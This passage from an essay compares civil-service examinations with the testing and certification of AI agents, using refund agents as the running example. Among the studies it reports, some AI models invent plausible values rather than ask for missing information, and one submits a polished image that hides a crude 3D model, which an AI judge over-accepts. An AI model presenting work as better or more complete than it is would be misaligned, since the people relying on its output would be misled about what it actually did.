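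The early competitions provide unusual evidence about weaker candidates, because India needed officers so urgently that in some years more than 40% of those who sat the examination got in. Nearly a fifth of successful candidates up to 1879 had ranks too low to pass in any year from 1864 onwards. Marks in the open competition predicted these candidates' scores in the later examinations on law, history and languages about as well as they did for stronger candidates. This gives some support to the range restriction formula's assumption that an extra mark means the same thing at both ends of the list, although the evidence is about later examinations and not work in the districts.

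The finding that marks barely predicted later scores for Indian candidates is much less secure, because it is based on roughly ten people. Ten extra percentage points in the competition went with an estimated 1.5 more in the later examinations, but the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be as high as that for British candidates, which was about seven.

The reported Indian advantage of 1.5 standard deviations in the later examinations also looks too large. The figures in the table that reports it are identical to those in an appendix table, where they apply to a candidate who scored zero in the competition. For a candidate with an average mark, the appendix figures imply an advantage of about 9 percentage points, or just over half a standard deviation. The competition very probably kept out capable Indians, especially since nobody could sit it in India until 1922, but we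 can't tell from these ten careers how many.

### Judges in Brazil

*Selecting Top Bureaucrats* (Dahis, Schiavon and Scot, 2025) comes closer to testing whether officials with higher marks perform better. It compares Brazilian state judges' ranks in the entrance examination with the number of cases they later decided. Candidates sit a multiple-choice test, a written paper, two practice judgments (one civil, one criminal) and an oral examination, and receive a few points for earlier achievements. Often more than 100 people compete for each post.

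Raw case counts would be misleading, because a judge in a criminal court decides about 20 cases a month and one in a small-claims court nearly 50. But most judges worked in several courts between 2009 and 2015, and courts assign cases at random among the judges who can hear them. The researchers could therefore estimate how much of the output followed the judge from court to court and how much stayed with the court:

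cases decided = judge's part + court's part + adjustments for month and workload + error

Judges accounted for at least 23% of the variation. The 2021 working version of the study covers 2,881 judges with known examination ranks. Those who ranked in the top fifth of their intake decided about 21% more cases than those in the bottom fifth.

In the same data, a final mark one standard deviation higher went with performance only 0.07 standard deviations higher, a weak correlation (*r* of about 0.07). This is compatible with the 21% difference because judges' output varies so much that a 21% difference is small compared with the rest of the variation.

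Range restriction is probably severe here. If the states selected the top 1% of candidates purely on marks, and the marks followed a bell curve, *u* would be about 3.2 and the corrected correlation about 0.2. Dahis and colleagues don't make this estimate, which requires guessing about the 99% who never became judges. They say their data can't show whether the examination picks the best candidates overall.

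The researchers had separate marks for each part of the examination for 619 of the judges. Only the civil practice judgment clearly predicted later output, with a coefficient of 0.105. The coefficients for the written paper and the oral examination, which both carry more weight in the final mark, were close to zero. The civil result fits the case for work samples, since writing judgments is a large part of the job. But the criminal practice judgment is also a work sample, and its coefficient was less than half as large and could not be distinguished from chance. With six parts tested, one could also appear predictive by chance.

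Deciding more cases does not necessarily make a court better, and Dahis and colleagues had no data on how often higher courts overturned the decisions. They found that the judges who decided more cases also held more hearings, so these judges were probably not just skipping steps. Still, this is evidence about speed, and an examination that selected for hasty judgment could produce some of the same results.

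### The Pendleton Act in two agencies

Researchers can't tell from the marks of people who passed whether an examination keeps out the right people. This matters most for licensing examinations in medicine and law, because people who never pass have no patients or clients whose outcomes could be measured. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing places that introduced an examination requirement with places that did not.

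Such a comparison also shows whether the organisation improves, which may not happen even if marks predict how well individuals work. The Pendleton Act of 1883 is a good test because it applied the same rules to two large federal agencies. At first it covered only post offices and customs districts with at least 50 employees, so researchers can compare these offices with smaller ones before and after the change.

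Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, found that the reform made postal delivery more accurate. Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, found no significant improvement in how cheaply the customs service collected revenue. The figures below come from the two articles' working papers.

| | Post offices (Aneja and Xu) | Customs districts (Moreira and Pérez) |
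| --- | --- | --- |
| Places reformed | 23 cities in 1883, nearly 600 by 1893 | 11 districts |
| Staff who had to sit an examination | All new clerks and carriers | New staff earning $900 or more, except top managers |
| Staff turnover | Down 25–28% | Down 27% |
| Change in who was hired | None detected | More people from professional jobs in examined posts |
| Performance | 15–20% fewer delivery errors | No significant change in revenue per dollar spent |

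Part of the contrast may be statistical. With only eleven reformed districts, the customs estimates can't exclude a rise in revenue of up to 21%, and Aneja and Xu note that their result lies within the range those estimates allow. The measures also differ. Delivery errors depend directly on the clerks who sort the mail, and staff from another branch of the postal service recorded them, so a local office could not hide its mistakes. Customs revenue depends on trade and tariffs as well as on the people who collect it.

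The exemptions probably mattered too. Customs managers could still give posts paying less than $900 a year to anyone they liked, and they created many more of these posts. The share of staff in exempt posts rose by 18 percentage points, from less than 15% before the reform. In Burlington, Vermont, the number of posts subject to examination fell from 21 to 3 within a few years. The Civil Service Commission explained that managers could take people out of the examined grades by cutting their pay or changing their job titles. District heads, who Moreira and Pérez find mattered for results, remained political appointees. Clerks and carriers in the reformed post offices had no such exemptions.

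If a firm required a certificate only for refunds above $50, a manager might be similarly tempted to split a $90 refund into two payments and give both to an uncertified agent.

The two studies disagree about whether the act protected staff from dismissal. Aneja and Xu say it shielded them from political firing, but Moreira and Pérez point out that it gave nobody tenure. The Civil Service Commission wrote in 1883 that officials could still remove people for partisan reasons, though no longer for refusing to do political work or to give money to a party. The lack of tenure may have mattered little in practice, because a politician who can't give the vacancy to a friend has much less reason to create one. Turnover fell by about a quarter in both agencies, so protection from dismissal doesn't easily explain why only one of them clearly improved, unless experience was worth more in sorting mail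 than in valuing imports.

It does help to explain the improvement in the post office. The gains were largest in election years, when the winning side used to replace many of the staff. Five years after the reform, about half the workers in an average reformed office were still patronage appointees, and they too stayed longer in their jobs. Aneja and Xu found no sign that the examination had changed the kind of person hired, although they had only rough measures of this, such as age, literacy and place of birth.

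The postal study is thus good evidence for a stable workforce but little evidence on whether marks predict performance. The customs study found the opposite pattern, with better-qualified recruits but no visible gain for the organisation. Later reforms have also had mixed results. An independent assessment of 71 civil service reforms funded by the World Bank, cited in *Civil Service Reform and Organizational Practices* (Moreira and Pérez, 2022), rated only 42% of them successful. In the American post office, the examination seems to have helped mainly because local politicians could no longer hand out the vacancies.

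## Whether test scores predict how AI agents perform at work

Robertson could check whether scores on the Indian Civil Service examination predicted performance at work because superiors in British India left records of how the successful candidates did. To do the same for AI refund agents, a researcher would need test scores for many agents, records of how those agents handled real refunds, and an agreed measure of success.

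The closest existing studies lack at least one of these. A study needs about 85 agents for a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and agents built on the same model count for less because they share its weaknesses. It should include agents with poor scores, since leaving them out would narrow the range of scores and hide much of the relationship. The shops would also have to agree on what counts as a good decision. If they counted only refunds they later regretted, an agent that refused every refund would look perfect.

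Test scores and work records also tend to be held by different organizations. Developers publish benchmark scores but see little of how agents perform for customers, and the firms that use the agents often have no scores. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without a benchmark. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Five teams had built their own tests, mostly from existing data such as logs and support tickets, but these tests were too specific to reuse.

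An agent may decide thousands of refunds in a month, so a shop that only wants to check one agent can compare the agent's test score on each duty with its share of correct decisions on the same duty at work. This would show whether the test overstates how well that agent performs, but not whether the test would rank another supplier's agent correctly.

### A competition with hidden questions

In autumn 2025, 149 teams registered for a competition to build agents for industrial maintenance tasks such as diagnosing chiller faults and drafting work orders. Teams tried their agents on a public set of scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on a hidden set. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) compared the results in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*.

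In the planning track, where teams improved how the agent planned its work, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams. In the execution track, where teams improved how the agent carried out a fixed plan, it was −0.13 across 13 teams.

The execution result is weak evidence, though it looks alarming. With only 13 teams, the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.45. Each set had 11 scenarios, and an agent with a 55% chance of solving each one will often solve two or three more in one set than in another. Luck could easily explain why the public leader fell from eight scenarios to five and two other teams rose from five to seven. Every team also had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the agents probably differed little in ability. Only 24 named teams scored above zero.

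The planning result is firmer. Teams that ranked well on the public test also tended to rank well on the hidden test, but the average score fell from 54% to 43%. Some fall was likely anyway, because the organisers had picked each team's best public attempt, and a best attempt is usually partly due to luck.

The hidden scenarios were a better check than the public ones because they covered types of equipment that the teams had not seen. But both sets ran in the same software environment, an AI judge scored them, and no engineer repaired a machine on an agent's advice. To find out whether the agents would help a factory, someone would have to count how often engineers overrode them and how many breakdowns they prevented.

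### Ranking agents by how well their results carry over

To address this problem, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity instead of average score. It defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on one set of tasks and their ranks on another. This is a weaker standard than the one used in studies of human selection, which compare test scores with job performance.

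They propose three checks, each harder than the last. The mildest sets aside a random part of a benchmark and tests whether the ranking holds there. The next sets aside a whole type of equipment, so that an evaluator might rank agents on chillers and then check the ranking on hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewrites the tasks without changing what they ask, for example by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant detail. Each agent then gets a score:

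score = *α* × (average result) − *β* × (variation in rank across the checks) − *γ* × (spread of results across scenarios)

The evaluator would choose the weights *α*, *β* and *γ* so that scores on the mildest check best predict ranks on the other two. By its own criteria, the proposal would be refuted if, for example, rankings correlated at 0.85 or more on at least two of the three checks, because there would then be little instability to worry about. Even the competition's planning result is not clearly below that threshold, since its interval extends to about 0.85.

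The harder checks would probably catch real weaknesses. In a maintenance benchmark that *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites, the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors. The pass rate also fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests used the vague phrasing of a busy operator. A refund agent that does well on clearly worded complaints might similarly do worse on vague ones such as "it came broken again".

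The last term in the formula needs more work. It uses the interquartile range, which is the gap between the result a quarter of the way up from the bottom and the result a quarter of the way down from the top. If scenarios are marked pass or fail, this gap is zero for an agent that passes 80% of them and for one that passes 20%, while an agent that passes half gets the full penalty. Marking scenarios on a finer scale would reduce the problem.

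Patel and El Maghraoui's team has not set the weights or run the study, and it acknowledges that it has no data linking such rankings to results in deployed systems. Its proposal would improve leaderboards, but a shop would still have to find out how the top agent handles the shop's customers.

### Rankings hold up better than scores

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) suggests that rankings of agents are more stable than the competition implies. It covers eight benchmarks and more than 70 model configurations, and tests whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks predict its result on the whole. With the best methods, predicted and actual rankings had correlations between 0.90 and 0.96, even for agents with an unfamiliar harness. Predictions of the actual scores got much worse, explaining 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest comparison but 65%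 when the harness was new.

This comparison favors the benchmarks, because the selected tasks are part of the total they are used to predict. Rankings on different benchmarks agree less. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 across six benchmarks.

Stable rankings help a shop choose between suppliers, but whether to remove the approval step depends on the score itself, which can vary greatly with the harness. *AlphaEval* (2026) contains 94 tasks drawn from the requirements of firms that use agents. The model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in the Claude Code harness and 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Results also ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so the overall score would mislead a firm that wanted help with recruitment.

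### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers some of the best evidence on whether passing a test means acceptable work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change fixes the problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether the people who run such projects would accept changes that passed the tests.

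METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, hired four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. METR treated this as the best achievable result and divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68.

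After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed. On average, the agents' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score. Some rejections were for style, which a project could fix with clearer instructions. Others were for changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and those changes should have failed the test.

The comparison disadvantages the agents in one respect, because they got a single attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR expects that better instructions and feedback would remove many of the faults. The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all released by late 2025. Newer models have overtaken all of them, so the figure of one half describes agents that few firms would now choose.

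METR's results are also evidence that higher test scores go with more useful code, since maintainers accepted more of the work of newer, higher-scoring models. Acceptance seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than scores, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. METR still considers benchmarks informative and objects only to reading a 60% score as a 60% success rate at work.

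Tests can also understate what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular fix, not every valid solution. METR found this in just one of the 27 problems it checked. Limits on tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, may matter more. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of cybersecurity tests in which results kept improving until agents had used 50 million tokens. Most tests stop agents much earlier.

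### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work because it uses real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects span 23 fields, are worth more than $140,000 and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent gets the client's brief and files and produces everything the client ordered. Human judges compare the result with a paid professional's work and count the project as automated if a client would find the agent's work at least as good.

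When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates these results to July 2026 but gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The number of projects the best agent completed acceptably rose from about 6 to about 38 in less than a year. Labs have released stronger models since July, so these figures probably understate what the best agents can do now.

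Some of the gain came from better harnesses. In the newer runs, a second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The agents could also work for up to 24 hours, with a budget of $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5.

The Center also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge, which it first adjusted to match human verdicts on older models.

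| Model | Human judges accepted | AI judge accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.90, but more than half of the work it accepted from the two new models can't have met the human standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to notice this. A shop that lets an AI model mark its refund examination should therefore have people mark a sample too, and do so again for each new agent.

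Projects in the index still differ from a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that an agent could take over a whole occupation. A freelancer's work includes finding out what a confused client wants, which an agent given a finished brief doesn't have to do.

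### When a person does part of the work

An agent that does well alone may do worse when it depends on a person for information. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized study in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and what care to seek. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

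The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone from the full descriptions, but the people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users left out important details and didn't always take up the model's correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

All three models date from 2024, and the study's figures shouldn't be applied to current ones, which may be better at drawing out what a patient has forgotten to mention. But a refund test made of complete files has the same gap as the medical papers, because real customers give the wrong order number or forget to say that the parcel was a gift. The shop can test for this by having employees play customers who reveal the facts only when the agent asks.

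### Examinations validated on people

AI models have been passing bar and medical licensing exams for several years. Even if these exams predict well which graduates will make good lawyers or doctors, they may predict much less about how AI models perform at work.

Examiners leave out many skills because nearly every human candidate has them. A law graduate who can analyse a contract can almost certainly remember what the client said yesterday and ask for a missing page. Other skills vary among graduates but tend to come with high marks, since the years of study and practice that raise marks also build these skills. An exam can therefore predict the quality of a lawyer's work without testing most of what the work requires.

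An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that performance depends on a tested skill *T*, such as legal knowledge, and an untested skill *U*, such as managing a case over several months:

performance = 0.2 × *T* + 0.8 × *U*

*T* and *U* have the same spread. If they correlate at 0.6 among human candidates, marks in *T* correlate with performance at 0.73, which would make an excellent examination. If they are unrelated among AI agents, marks in the same examination correlate with the agents' performance at only 0.24. Even if *T* and *U* rise together among agents, an agent that scores as well as a lawyer in *T* may have far less *U* than the lawyer, so the human pass mark could let through unfit agents.

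*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that test scores predict performance at work. It reviews 27 papers on agents' failures and finds that agents competent in separate skills do not reliably succeed at whole tasks. In one early study, only 0.6% of GPT-4's travel plans met every requirement, though it met single requirements far more often. Newer models with separate checking software reached about 65%. In another study, models that lacked a piece of information tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it. Many of these figures are old, and the review also finds solid progress in choosing tools, short web tasks and narrow programming jobs.

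The argument has limits, because the benchmark correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 are all positive, so agents that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. Agents may also have useful skills that an examination written for people misses, such as reading every page of a long file without getting tired. Even among people, an examination can predict performance in one group but not in another, as may have happened with Indian candidates in British India. Validity always depends on both the examination and the candidates, so somebody has to estimate it again for agents.

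How hard a question is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for agents. In the Remote Labor Index, agents did not succeed less often on projects that took professionals longer. They finished in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. An examiner can reasonably assume that a human clerk who passes a test on hard refunds will manage easy ones, but should test an agent on both.

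### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent can also give a different answer to the same question tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of airline customer service. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in its answers. For each task they calculated:

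consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent's overall figure is the average across tasks.

Suppose a shop has two refund agents that are both right 80% of the time. The first always gets four kinds of request right and always gets the fifth wrong, so its consistency is 1. The shop can send the fifth kind to an employee and let the agent handle the rest. The second gets every kind right four times out of five, so its consistency is 0.36, and the shop can't remove its errors by excluding particular kinds of request. Both agents could get the same mark on a single run of the examination.

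Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. But in the score table on the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, rankings by accuracy and by overall reliability correlate at about 0.88, so a test score does carry some information about reliability. Part of this correlation is built into the measures, since an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. The four most accurate agents solved 75% to 80% of tasks and had consistency scores between 0.81 and 0.87. The least accurate agent solved 17% and still scored 0.80 because it failed consistently. An early version of the study counted every task with mixed results as zero, so figures quoted from it make agents look more erratic than they were.

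The agents lost between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. They did much better when a tool failed or returned its data in a different format. A test of how agents handle refunds should therefore include several wordings of the same complaint.

The results on confidence matter most for an agent that has to pass hard cases to a person. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence. They then calculated how often a success received a higher rating than a failure; random ratings would give 0.5. The most accurate agent reached only 0.54. A shop that told this agent to escalate whenever its confidence was low would catch few of its mistakes.

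On the airline tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, broke the rules much less often than their predecessors, and serious violations were rare. An AI model judged the violations, and the results cover only 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. The results are too limited to estimate how often a particular shop's agent would pay the wrong amount, but they are a good reason to make the amount a separate part of the examination and to run each of those tasks several times.

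## Turning a score into a permission

Once the shop has tested its refund agent on each duty, it has to decide what score is good enough. Professions usually set the passing score for human candidates by consulting experienced practitioners.

### How professions set pass marks

In 1971 the psychologist William Angoff described the most widely used method for setting an exam's pass mark. For each question, every judge on a panel estimates the chance that a minimally competent candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, would answer correctly. The average of these estimates becomes the recommended pass mark.

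*Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) gives an example with 13 judges and 10 questions. Each judge pictured 100 minimally competent candidates and estimated, in two rounds, how many would answer each question correctly. The final average was 73.8%, so the passing score was 8 out of 10. The judges' individual averages still ranged from 63% to 79%, and the most lenient judge's estimates alone would have set the passing score at 7. Cizek also reports that a 1993 study for the National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges may be unable to keep a borderline candidate in mind.

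The panel normally only recommends a pass mark. NCSBN, which runs the licensing examination for American nurses, scheduled its panel to recommend the 2026 mark for registered nurses in July 2025 and its board to evaluate the recommendation in December. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX?*, the board now also considers a survey of nurse educators and employers. The employers' answers are useful because employers see how newly licensed nurses perform.

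Angoff's method is harder to use for AI agents. A nursing tutor has taught many borderline students, but nobody has comparable experience of borderline refund agents, which may fail questions that people find easy. Work samples offer a more direct method. If the shop's test consists of refund requests drawn at random from its files, the agent's share of wrong decisions is an estimate of its error rate at work, whereas a nurse who scores 73.8% on a written paper will not necessarily mishandle a quarter of her patients. The shop can then work out what error rate it can accept and set the pass mark accordingly.

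### The costs of two errors

Raising a pass mark reduces false passes but fails more candidates who deserve to pass. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, point out that wrongly passing an airline pilot clearly does more harm than wrongly failing one, but that people disagree about which error is worse for school pupils. They conclude that no method can find a "true" pass mark, because the choice depends on values. *How to Set Standards* argues that certifying competence is meant to guarantee quality, so examiners should pass only candidates they are confident exceed the standard.

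*Delegation Rights* notes that a certifier who demands high confidence before passing an agent in effect applies a stricter standard than the published one. If the standard is too strict, providers may not seek a certificate at all. The paper recommends appeals and retests for good agents that fail, and monitoring and suspension for bad agents that pass.

For a single permission, the shop can compare the costs directly:

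grant the permission if expected benefit > probability of failure × harm of a failure

Removing the approval step mainly saves the employee's time. If checking a refund costs $1.50 and a wrong payment loses the whole amount, the shop can accept an error rate of up to 3% on $50 refunds (1.50 ÷ 50), 1.5% on $100 refunds and 0.75% on $200 refunds. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a more general rule, in which more severe actions require more confidence.

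A single pass mark can't suit every refund, because the loss from an error depends on the size of the refund. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose approving agents that pass at least 95% of test scenarios, requiring human sign-off for those between 80% and 95%, and rejecting the rest. They also say that more autonomy should require more tests and a higher mark, but their bands don't account for the size of the loss. If an agent wrongly pays 5% of $50 refunds, the errors cost the shop an average of $2.50 per refund, which is more than the $1.50 the agent saves. With $10 refunds, the same error rate costs 50 cents per refund.

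The comparison becomes more complicated when one mistake leads to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the expected cost per action as:

*T* = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* measures how much unreviewed mistakes spread. If *β* is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything when *h* exceeds *c* and nothing otherwise. If mistakes spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheaper. In one worked example, where *h* is a third of *c*, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. In another, where *h* is 80% of *c*, it leaves 8% unreviewed.

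The formula holds only if reviewers catch every mistake. If the shop's employee catches only half of the wrong refunds, each review prevents half as much harm, so the error rate must be twice as high before approval is worth its cost.

The rule also depends on whose losses count. When a benefits agency stops requiring a caseworker's approval, the agency saves money, but a wrongly refused family bears most of the harm. The agency has to count the family's loss too, or it will accept too many mistakes.

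### How many of those who pass are fit

Employers usually can't measure a candidate's error rate directly, so they rely on a test that correlates with performance. Suppose that half of all candidates are fit for the job and half pass the test. If scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, the standard model of two related bell curves, then:

share of passers who are fit = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

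We can see why by treating performance as *r* × score + √(1 − *r*²) × everything else. On a graph with score on the horizontal axis and everything else on the vertical axis, the candidates form a circular cloud. Those who pass fill the right half of the cloud, and those who are fit fill another half, rotated from the first by the angle whose cosine is *r*. The formula gives the overlap as a share of those who pass.

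A general ability test with an *r* of 0.31 raises the share of fit people from 50% among all candidates to about 60% among those who pass. A job knowledge test with an *r* of 0.40 raises it to 63%. Even an *r* of 0.90, far above any estimate for the hiring methods described earlier, raises it only to 86%, so one in seven of those who pass would be unfit.

With a higher pass mark, candidates who pass are more likely to be fit, but many fit candidates fail. With an *r* of 0.40, if only the top tenth of candidates pass, about 77% of those who pass are fit, but roughly 85% of the fit candidates fail. The results also depend on the quality of the applicants. If only a tenth of candidates are fit and half pass, about 15% of those who pass are fit.

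A shop faces similar odds if it relies on a supplier's general benchmark score instead of testing the agent on its own refund requests.

### How many trials a permission needs

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 100-item exam without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance falls to 5% over 300 items, so a perfect score on 300 items is good evidence that an agent's true failure rate is below 1%.

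If an agent has no failures in *n* independent trials, its failure rate is below 1 − *δ*^(1/*n*), where *δ* is the chance of error that the examiner accepts. At 95% confidence, this bound is about 3/*n*. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the formula to automated control systems, calculates that about 45 clean runs support a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. An agent needs about 30,000 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

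An examiner can allow some failures by running more trials. For a 1% standard, about 470 trials with one failure, or about 630 with two, are as convincing as 300 with none. The examiner should fix the number of trials and the permitted failures in advance, because an examiner who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will certify too many bad agents.

An agent can sit a 30,000-question examination, which no human candidate could do. At the median cost of 44 cents per task in the customer-service benchmark that Ndzomga studied, 300 trials would cost about $130 and 30,000 would cost about $13,000. Finding 30,000 settled refund requests with reliable answers may be harder than paying for the trials.

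The trials also have to be independent and representative. If the shop writes 30 requests and has an AI model reword each one ten times, it has 300 items but perhaps only 30 independent tests of the agent's judgment. Thirty clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%, not 1%. If the shop tests only requests in English, even 30,000 clean trials are weak evidence of how the agent will handle requests in Spanish.

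Whether errors are independent also matters within a task. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that an agent with a 95% success rate on each step completes 20 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time. It calls this an upper bound because errors are often correlated, but if each step still succeeds 95% of the time, clustered errors leave more runs without a mistake. Likewise, a bad agent is more likely to get a perfect score on an examination if one weakness causes most of its mistakes.

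A low failure rate may not be enough against someone who can keep trying. If a fraudster's trick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, whether an agent could complete a dangerous task that has several stages. In their example, the task has four stages and the agent has failed all ten test trials at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that limit for only 10 attempts.

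These limits assume that success at each stage is no more likely in deployment than in the test. Similar reasoning applies to a fraudster who has to get past several of the refund agent's checks. The shop can therefore use the same test result to justify a broader permission if it makes rejected claimants start again and limits how often they can apply.

### Retakes and picking the best version

Suppose a developer has ten versions of an agent, each of which fails 3% of the time, and the exam requires all 100 items to be correct. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing. If all ten take the exam and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. The developer could then submit a version that passed, although it is no better than the other nine.

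Retakes create the same problem when the agent hasn't changed. If it fails and later passes, the difference is due to chance, whereas a human candidate may have studied and improved between attempts.

The simplest remedy is to let developers choose their best version using practice exams, then give that version one new exam. If several versions must take the real exam, the examiner can make it longer. With ten versions and a maximum failure rate of 1%, each version would need about 530 trials without a failure, instead of 300, to keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5%.

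Choosing between similar versions also takes more trials than developers usually run. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) estimates that when an agent's options for recovering from a failure differ in success rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, certifying the best one would require hundreds or thousands of runs of each. A leaderboard lead of a few points on 50 tasks is therefore a poor reason to prefer one refund agent over another.

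### One false pass in every shop

Suppose 5% of certified clerks and 5% of certified agents are unfit despite passing the exam. A company that hires 100 certified clerks can expect about five unfit ones. If it instead runs 100 copies of one certified agent, there is a 95% chance that all the copies are fit and a 5% chance that none is. The expected number of unfit workers is the same, but the company could probably absorb the mistakes of five unfit clerks more easily than those of 100 unfit agents.

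Mistakes by copies of an agent also tend to affect the same people. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank while staff kept control of the decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. Every copy of this agent would have had the same fault, whereas a tired clerk might miss one name and catch the next.

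A trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others, and fraudsters can exploit this. A certifier should therefore require stronger evidence for an agent that will run in thousands of shops than for one that will run in a single shop. But with many copies in use, shops can also discover a rare fault sooner, and the developer can then correct it in every copy at once.

### An average or a minimum in each subject

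An examination with several subjects can require a certain average or a minimum in each. Zieky and Perie give the example of a student who scores 20 in geometry, where 26 is required, and 36 in algebra, where 30 is required. The student has enough marks in total but fails if each subject has its own minimum. Zieky and Perie think averages make sense for many school subjects, but not for an English test in which excellent reading would make up for an inability to speak.

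Refund decisions are more like the English test. Suppose 10% of requests are fraudulent, and the agent decides 99% of honest requests correctly but only 60% of fraudulent ones. Its overall accuracy is 95.1%, enough for outright approval under Tuan and Sanyal's bands, yet it pays 40% of fraudulent requests.

With minimums, a good candidate can fail because of an unlucky result in one short section. If a fit agent has a 95% chance of passing each of five sections, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 77% of the time. This is another reason to set a minimum number of items for each duty.

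The same choice arises when a harness decides whether to allow a single action. A risk score might add 0.5 for suspected fraud, 0.3 for a wrong amount and 0.2 for a missing order, and block the refund if the total reaches 0.6. A refund whose only warning is suspected fraud would then go through. The alternative is to block the refund on any warning. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no warnings that can each occur alone, the score makes the same decisions as this rule only if its limit is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.2. Neither method catches a problem that the harness doesn't check for.

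### General licences and separate permissions

A driving licence lets people drive on roads and in weather that their test did not include. This works reasonably well because people who are good at one driving skill tend to be good at others, and because drivers can avoid conditions they dislike, such as ice. Even so, most countries require separate tests for motorcycles and lorries.

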